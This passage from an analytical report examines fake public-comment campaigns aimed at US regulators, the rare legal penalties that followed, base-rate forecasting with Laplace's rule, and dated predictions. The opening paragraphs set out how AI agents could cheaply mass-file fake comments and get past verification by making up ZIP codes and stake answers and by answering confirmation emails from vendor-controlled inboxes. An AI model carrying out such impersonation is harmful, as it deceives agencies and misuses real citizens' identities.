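If a worker earning $15 an hour needs three minutes to complete the public form, filing costs 75 cents a comment, more than the broadband industry paid per comment for everything. If an agent uses 20,000 tokens to read the page and fill in the boxes, filing costs between 2 and 50 cents at the same assumed prices. An ordinary script is cheaper, but it breaks when the form changes, and a CAPTCHA may stop it. An agent can adapt to new layouts and to different agencies' forms. The student who filed 7.7 million comments had to know how to program, and Weiss had to train a model and write his own filing software,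 but someone with an agent could describe the job in a paragraph.

Agents also make it practical to comment on proposals that few people follow. The average docket on Regulations.gov has about 317 comments, and most have far fewer, so a few hundred fake comments could outnumber the real ones without making the total large enough for reporters to notice. Weiss's 1,001 comments made up more than half of Idaho's Medicaid docket.

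Honest people can use this ability too. Planning Magazine describes a British AI service that can send a citizen's objection to every housing project under review. The comments are not fake, because a real citizen agreed to them, but each one takes almost no effort. Senator Cabaldon argues that officials have relied on the effort behind comments to judge how much people care. A council that receives the same resident's objection to forty projects learns that the resident dislikes new housing but not much about any one site.

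The most serious effect may be to weaken the checks that agencies are considering. Nader Afzalan, who studies community feedback at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests asking commenters for a ZIP code or about their stake in the issue, such as whether they cycle regularly when the subject is bike lanes. An AI agent could take the answers from a marketing list or make them up. It could also use inboxes that the vendor controls to send plausible replies to confirmation emails, so agencies would have to fall back on letters and phone calls.

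## How far the record can forecast the law's response

A forecast of what will happen to the vendors behind the 2025 and 2026 campaigns has to start from the base rate, meaning how often past campaigns led to a penalty. Since 2014, reporters, officials or the supposed senders have publicly reported signs of fake messages in at least fifteen American campaigns aimed at a pending government decision. Only one of the fifteen, the broadband industry's 2017 campaign, is known to have led to a penalty.

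### Fifteen campaigns

| Campaign | Official investigation of the senders | Vendor paid a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FCC sports blackout rule, 2014 | None known | No |
| FCC net neutrality, 2014 | None known | No |
| OneWest and CIT bank merger, 2015 | None known | No |
| Labor Department retirement advice rule, 2015 | None known | No |
| Payday lending rule, 2016 | None known | No |
| Texas school subsidies, 2017 | District attorney, closed without findings | No |
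| FCC net neutrality, industry side, 2017 | New York and others | Yes |
| FCC net neutrality, student's comments, 2017 | New York | No |
| South Carolina utility sale, 2018 | State police, no public result | No |
| SEC proxy voting rules, 2019 | Congressional hearing only | No |
| Southern California gas heaters, 2025 | None announced | Not so far |
| Bay Area air rules, 2025 | None announced | Not so far |
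| North Carolina pipeline, 2025 | None announced | Not so far |
| Labor Department 401(k) rule, 2026 | None announced | Not so far |
| Federal gun purchase form, 2026 | None announced | Not so far |

In these campaigns, no funder is known to have paid a penalty, no prosecutor is known to have filed criminal charges, and no agency or legislature is known to have reopened a decision because of the fake submissions.

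The list leaves out the older scandals that Walker describes, which relied on small numbers of handpicked letters. It also leaves out the net neutrality vendors' other campaigns, because hardly any of those would have come to light without New York's investigation. Although LCX worked on both the Texas and South Carolina campaigns, they have their own rows because legislators there raised the alarm themselves.

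Officials ignored several early cases. In 2014, football fans found their names on letters asking the FCC to keep a rule that blacked out some games on television when attendance was low. Government records later showed that the National Football League was involved, according to Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018). The FCC scrapped the rule anyway, and nobody pursued the senders.

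The bank merger is more troubling because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, cited public support in its approval after learning that some of the supporting comments were fake, according to documents obtained by The Intercept and summarised by Techdirt. It used that support as a justification even though agencies often say that the number of comments doesn't sway them.

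The five newest campaigns shouldn't count as enforcement failures yet, because none is two years old and New York took four years to reach its first settlements. The ten older campaigns give a fairer base rate, which should help predict the outcomes of the newer ones.

### Estimating from ten cases

Of the ten campaigns, one (10 percent) led to a penalty for a vendor and none led to a penalty for a funder. Zero is a poor forecast for funders, though, because ten campaigns are too few to show that they will never be penalized.

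Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is a simple correction. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next case at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For the bus, the rule gives 1 in 12, or about 8 percent.

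| Outcome | Among the ten older campaigns | Laplace estimate for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the senders | 4 | 42% |
| Penalty for a vendor | 1 | 17% |
| Penalty for a funder | 0 | 8% |
| Criminal charge | 0 | 8% |
| Reopened decision | 0 | 8% |

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not occurred in any of *n* independent cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. With ten cases the rule gives a limit of 30 percent, compared with 26 percent by exact calculation, because the approximation is a little high in small samples.

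On the count alone, funders could be paying penalties in as many as a quarter of campaigns, since a run of ten without one would then be only moderately surprising. Bringing that upper limit down to 5 percent would take about 60 campaigns without a funder penalty.

Laplace's rule biases the forecast upward because it gives 50 percent when there are no cases. Nobody who knew the law would have started by giving a funder an even chance of being penalised. The 8 percent figures therefore reflect the rule's assumption more than the record, and the chapter on liability gives good reasons for a lower estimate.

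### Why six settlements are close to one case

Six of the nine firms in the industry campaign paid settlements to New York. Laplace's rule turns that record into a 7 in 11, or 64 percent, chance of a penalty. This estimate roughly fits a firm that a determined state attorney general is already investigating as part of the largest case on record. It should not be applied to a vendor in North Carolina.

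For forecasting, the six settlements are closer to one case than to six independent ones, because the same office pursued all six firms under the same legal theory for work on the same campaign. If the attorney general had dropped the inquiry in 2018, probably none of the firms would have paid.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If *m* cases are correlated with strength *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always turn out the same way, they carry about as much information as

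*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent cases. For six settlements with a correlation of 0.9, that is 6 / 5.5, or about 1.1 cases. Even a correlation of 0.5 gives only 1.7. The correlation is less than perfect, because three of the nine firms didn't settle and the payments varied enormously, but it is surely high.

The ten older campaigns aren't fully independent either. LCX worked on three of them, and one New York investigation accounts for two of the four investigations in the table. The uncertainty is therefore wider than it would be for ten independent campaigns.

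### Followers for sale

The comment record is thin, so it makes sense to widen the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a base rate. Three related forms of deception drew a quicker legal response than fake comments did. They can't be used to estimate the rate, because they were chosen for having drawn a response, but they do show what prompted it.

Devumi sold fake social media followers, views and likes to people who wanted to look popular. The New York Times exposed the company on 27 January 2018. It had an estimated 3.5 million or more automated accounts, thousands of which used real people's details, according to Paul, Weiss' *Social Media Bot Company Devumi LLC Reaches $2.5 Million Settlement with FTC* (2019). Lead generators were doing something similar at about the same time, copying names for the FCC docket.

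New York and Florida each settled with Devumi for $50,000 in January 2019, twelve months after the exposure. The FTC followed in October 2019, 21 months after the exposure, with a $2.5 million judgment against the owner, German Calas. It suspended all but $250,000 of that, so the total due was about $350,000. Devumi had already dissolved in 2018.

The FTC's theory was that Devumi had given its customers the means to deceive others, which is itself a deceptive act. The theory covers a seller even when the customer knows what it is buying, a situation that state consumer law handled badly in the case of invented commenters. But the theory depends on commerce. The FTC argued that people use follower counts when deciding whom to hire or what to buy, and comment totals don't easily fit that description.

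Devumi filled more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers. Its customers included actors, athletes and law firm partners, but none were defendants in the FTC's case. As with the broadband companies, enforcers pursued the seller and not the buyers.

### A president's voice for $150

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice that told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and arranged for a New Orleans magician to clone the voice for $150. A calling firm placed 9,581 calls for him, according to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024).

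| Date | Event | Time since the calls |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2024 | FCC rules that existing robocall law covers AI voices | 18 days |
| May 2024 | FCC proposes a $6 million fine and New Hampshire brings criminal charges | 4 months |
| August 2024 | Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agrees to pay $1 million | 7 months |
| 26 September 2024 | FCC imposes the $6 million fine | 8 months |
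| June 2025 | Jury acquits Kramer on all 22 counts | 17 months |
| 21 November 2025 | Federal court orders Kramer to pay three voters $22,500 | 22 months |
| 4 June 2026 | Supreme Court rules that FCC fines bind only if the Justice Department sues | 28 months |

The 18-day ruling is weak evidence that regulators can move quickly on AI, because the FCC had opened that proceeding in 2023, before the calls, and the ruling only interpreted an existing law. Kramer's fine didn't depend on the ruling. He had made the calls appear to come from a number belonging to the household of a former state Democratic Party chair, and the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids that when the caller intends to defraud or cause harm. Because a violation doesn't depend on what the call says, as the FCC noted, a human impressionist would have been just as liable.

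The fine came to about $626 a call, roughly 800 times the 77 cents that Fluent paid per fake comment. Kramer has refused to pay it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He also refused to pay the three voters, who won by default when he failed to appear in court.

The consultant may never have to pay his fine because of a Supreme Court decision in a separate dispute between the FCC and AT&T and Verizon. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an FCC fine becomes mandatory only when the Justice Department sues to collect it. A telephone company that needs the FCC's goodwill has reason to settle anyway, as Lingo did, but a consultant with no licence to lose has much less reason to do so.

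The criminal case went worse for the state. A jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, although he admitted arranging the calls. According to Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, he argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned. His defence also noted that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

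A prosecution over fake comments might fail on similar arguments. A defendant who had filed a million of them could say that the agency doesn't decide by the number of comments, much as Kramer said that the primary didn't count.

The voters' civil suit did better against companies. According to Free Speech For People, a legal advocacy group that worked on the case, all three firms that delivered the calls settled. Most of the money actually paid in the robocall case, as in the comment cases, came from intermediary businesses.

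### The rule on fake reviews

The FTC's rule on fake consumer reviews came more slowly. The agency had already caught Sunday Riley, a cosmetics company whose managers posted reviews of their own products on Sephora's website between 2015 and 2017. Riley told employees to create three accounts each under different identities, and a manager described getting software to hide the company's internet address. The 2019 settlement included no payment, and two of the five commissioners voted against it. The FTC could seek civil penalties only if the company later broke the order.

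Under a rule, even a first violation can carry a penalty. The FTC gave first notice of its rule on fake reviews in the autumn of 2022 and adopted it in August 2024, about 22 months later and five years after the Sunday Riley settlement. The rule took effect that October. It bans reviews attributed to people who don't exist, whether a person or an AI system wrote them, and it bans buying or selling fake followers for commercial purposes. The maximum penalty when it took effect was $51,744 per violation.

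The most useful part here is the standard for buyers, which makes a business liable for buying fake reviews if it knew or should have known they were fake. New York did not pursue the broadband funders because it couldn't prove they had direct knowledge. Under a "should have known" test, the complaints that their lobbying firm saw and discussed would have counted heavily against the firm, and perhaps against the funders.

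Nobody has extended that test to public comments. In September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked whether to update a related rule, on impersonating governments and businesses, to address platforms' role in promoting scams. That rule protects agencies from being impersonated, but it does not protect citizens whom others impersonate in letters to agencies.

### What made the difference

The same New York office took 12 months to settle with Devumi and 48 months to reach its first settlements over the FCC comments, so how vigorously the office pursues cases can't explain the difference.

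Part of the answer is that Congress had already passed laws that covered the conduct. Section 5 of the FTC Act applied to Devumi's sales, and the caller ID statute applied to Kramer's spoofed number. The fake comments also violated existing consumer law, but only because the vendors lied about consent, and investigators had to prove those lies from business records.

The target of the deception also matters. The FCC regulates phone calls and wanted to stop this call, but it refused to help New York investigate fake comments in its own docket.

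The calls were much easier to trace than the comments. American phone companies run a registered group that traces suspicious calls back through each carrier. It answered the FCC's subpoena on 31 January 2024, ten days after the calls, and the trail led from Lingo through two related companies to Kramer. Public comments had no equivalent in 2017. The closest thing to one was GSA's later vetting of bulk filers, which ended in 2025.

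Finally, the victims noticed at once, and the owner of the spoofed number complained to the state at 9:11 the next morning. People whose names appear on fake comments usually have to search a docket to find out, and most never do.

The 2025 and 2026 campaigns have perhaps one and a half of these four advantages. California's new ban doesn't apply to conduct before January 2027, and the air districts have shown more interest in the fake comments they received than the FCC did. The advocacy platforms are named companies with records, so tracing should be easy, but only after someone issues a subpoena.

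### What the count leaves out

The table includes only cases that somebody noticed. New York also uncovered fraud in many of the vendors' other campaigns, and adding 100 of those to the ten older cases would lower the share that led to a penalty from one in ten to one in 110, or about 1 percent.

Even when a single campaign is unlikely to be exposed, a vendor that works on many campaigns runs the risk many times. If each campaign has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the firm, the chance that at least one of 100 does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. Once firms were exposed, the settlements also covered their other work. This kind of enforcement is therefore much better at catching repeat vendors than someone who runs a single campaign and stops.

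The record also depends heavily on one office, New York's. New York led the comment investigation and, with Florida, reached the first settlement with Devumi, so Devumi isn't an independent example of a state that enforces actively. Without New York, there might have been no vendor penalty in any of the ten older campaigns, since Colorado and San Diego joined a case it had built. Enforcement against the campaigns in California and North Carolina will mostly depend on other offices.

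Party politics probably affected who investigated. The three New York attorneys general who ran the case were Democrats, as was Colorado's, and the campaign had supported a Republican FCC. The FCC's refusal came under a Republican chairman, and it fined Kramer under Jessica Rosenworcel, who as a commissioner in 2017 had called for an investigation of the comments.

But politics doesn't explain every enforcement decision. New York's published findings included the student who had supported the Democrats' position. New Hampshire's Republican attorney general prosecuted Kramer, who according to Fortune (2024) had done some work for a Democratic presidential candidate. California's attorney general, a Democrat, has announced no action, although his allies have asked him to investigate a campaign against clean air rules.

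Politics may matter more for the federal cases. The fake or suspicious comments on 401(k) plans and gun forms supported the administration's proposals, and the federal prosecutors who could bring charges work for that administration.

AI could shift these odds in the investigators' favour. At the price and comment length assumed earlier, a small model could read every published comment on Regulations.gov for about $4,000. A watchdog group could then look for patterns in the small dockets that reporters never open, compare names with obituaries, and write to suspected victims. Many more people can now use AI to write a script like Assigned Media's.

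AI detection tools should raise the share of campaigns that somebody notices, but they would do less to shorten the time the law takes to respond. In the net neutrality case, reporters and researchers had found strong signs of fraud before the FCC voted, and most of the delay came afterwards. AI can help lawyers read a vendor's emails faster, but prosecutors still have to decide to open a case.

### The 2021 forecast

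In May 2021, just after New York's first settlements, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security expert Bruce Schneier published *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*. They argued that the net neutrality fakery was "detected because it was relatively crude", and that AI would soon produce enough convincing comments to drown out real citizens. The full title added that governments had no plan to stop such campaigns.

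The 2021 warning was right about governments. Federal agencies still don't check names, Congress has passed nothing, and the most visible federal response was to close the bulk filing channel. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that some agencies were considering systems to screen out AI-written comments, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

It is harder to forecast how the law would respond to a flood of AI-written comments. No known campaign has used AI to produce anything near the 8.5 million comments of 2017, and nobody has proved that AI wrote the comments in any of the five recent cases. The people who were caught also still used crude methods. E&E News reported that Dan Besse, a county commissioner in North Carolina, grew suspicious of the pipeline emails when one arrived from an address beginning "sexdemon". The 401(k) and gun form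 comments followed obvious templates.

That might mean the forecast was too early, or that the careful campaigns have gone unnoticed, as Farrell and Schneier predicted. A count of detected campaigns can't distinguish between these explanations. An agency could find out by writing to a random sample of commenters in ordinary dockets, including dockets nobody suspects, and phoning those who don't reply.

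Their explanation of how the 2017 campaign was exposed was also incomplete. The stolen names exposed LCX too, and better writing would not have hidden them.

### Seven predictions

The probabilities below are judgments based on the counts above and adjusted for other evidence. They cover events in the United States after early December 2026.

| Prediction | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters or officials identify another campaign in which at least three people, or their relatives, deny sending messages | End of 2027 | 85% |
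| A federal agency announces that it screens public comments for AI-written text | End of 2027 | 40% |
| A second state bans using AI to fake a person's contact with government | End of 2027 | 30% |
| A California prosecutor announces an investigation or case over the 2025 emails to either air district | End of 2027 | 15% |
| Congress requires agencies to check that a human sent each electronic comment | 3 January 2029 | 5% |
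| A vendor pays a penalty over fake comments or letters from a campaign that ran in 2025 or later | End of 2030 | 25% |
| A funder pays a penalty over such a campaign | End of 2030 | 6% |

At least three of the five recent campaigns meet this test, and reporters published the denials in all three in 2026. If discoveries continue at only two a year, the chance of a year without another is about 14 percent.

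Agencies are already considering screening comments, can buy the software, and need no new law to use it. But detectors make mistakes with formulaic writing, and an agency that discarded a real comment would give opponents an argument for overturning the rule. Some agencies may also screen without announcing it, in which case the prediction would technically fail even though screening had occurred.

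**A second state.** No legislator in either house voted against California's SB 1159 in the final votes, and a ban without an enforcement budget costs a state almost nothing. But legislatures have only one regular session before the deadline, and most states have had no scandal of their own. Federal pressure is another obstacle. In December 2025, President Trump was considering ways to push states to stop regulating AI, while 36 attorneys general opposed overriding state laws, according to Insurance Journal.

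Four of the ten older campaigns led to an investigation, each within weeks or months of the first complaints. California's prosecutors have announced nothing since advocates first asked them to act in February 2026. They may be investigating in private, and the state's main business fraud law allows four years to sue, which gives them until 2029. The Bay Area emails are the more promising case for an investigation, because the evidence of misused names is stronger and there are far fewer messages to check.

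No Congress since 2017 has passed such a requirement, and the current one has only weeks left. If we count it as a fifth failure, Laplace's rule gives the next Congress a 1 in 7 chance of passing one. That estimate is too high, because only one bill has passed the House.

If each of five campaigns independently has a 10 percent chance of leading to a vendor penalty, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one vendor pays. Laplace's rule, applied across the five campaigns, gives 54 percent. Both are too high, because the only campaign that led to penalties was hundreds of times larger than any of these, and no prosecutor is publicly working on them. But the prediction also covers undiscovered campaigns, including any in the next four years, and AI may make more of them visible. With New York's four-year lag, a case that begins by 2026 or early 2027 could finish in time.

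The same version of Laplace's rule for five campaigns gives a 31 percent chance of a **funder penalty**, nearly all of it from the rule's starting assumption. The legal obstacle is proving what the funder knew, which is hard when the work passes through a long chain of subcontractors. The forecast is no lower than 6 percent because AI could shorten that chain. Kramer wrote the script, chose the phone number and sent the instructions himself, so the FCC had no trouble showing what he knew. A trade group that tells its own AI agent to file 100,000 comments would be in much the same position, with no vendor to blame and its instructions saved in a log.
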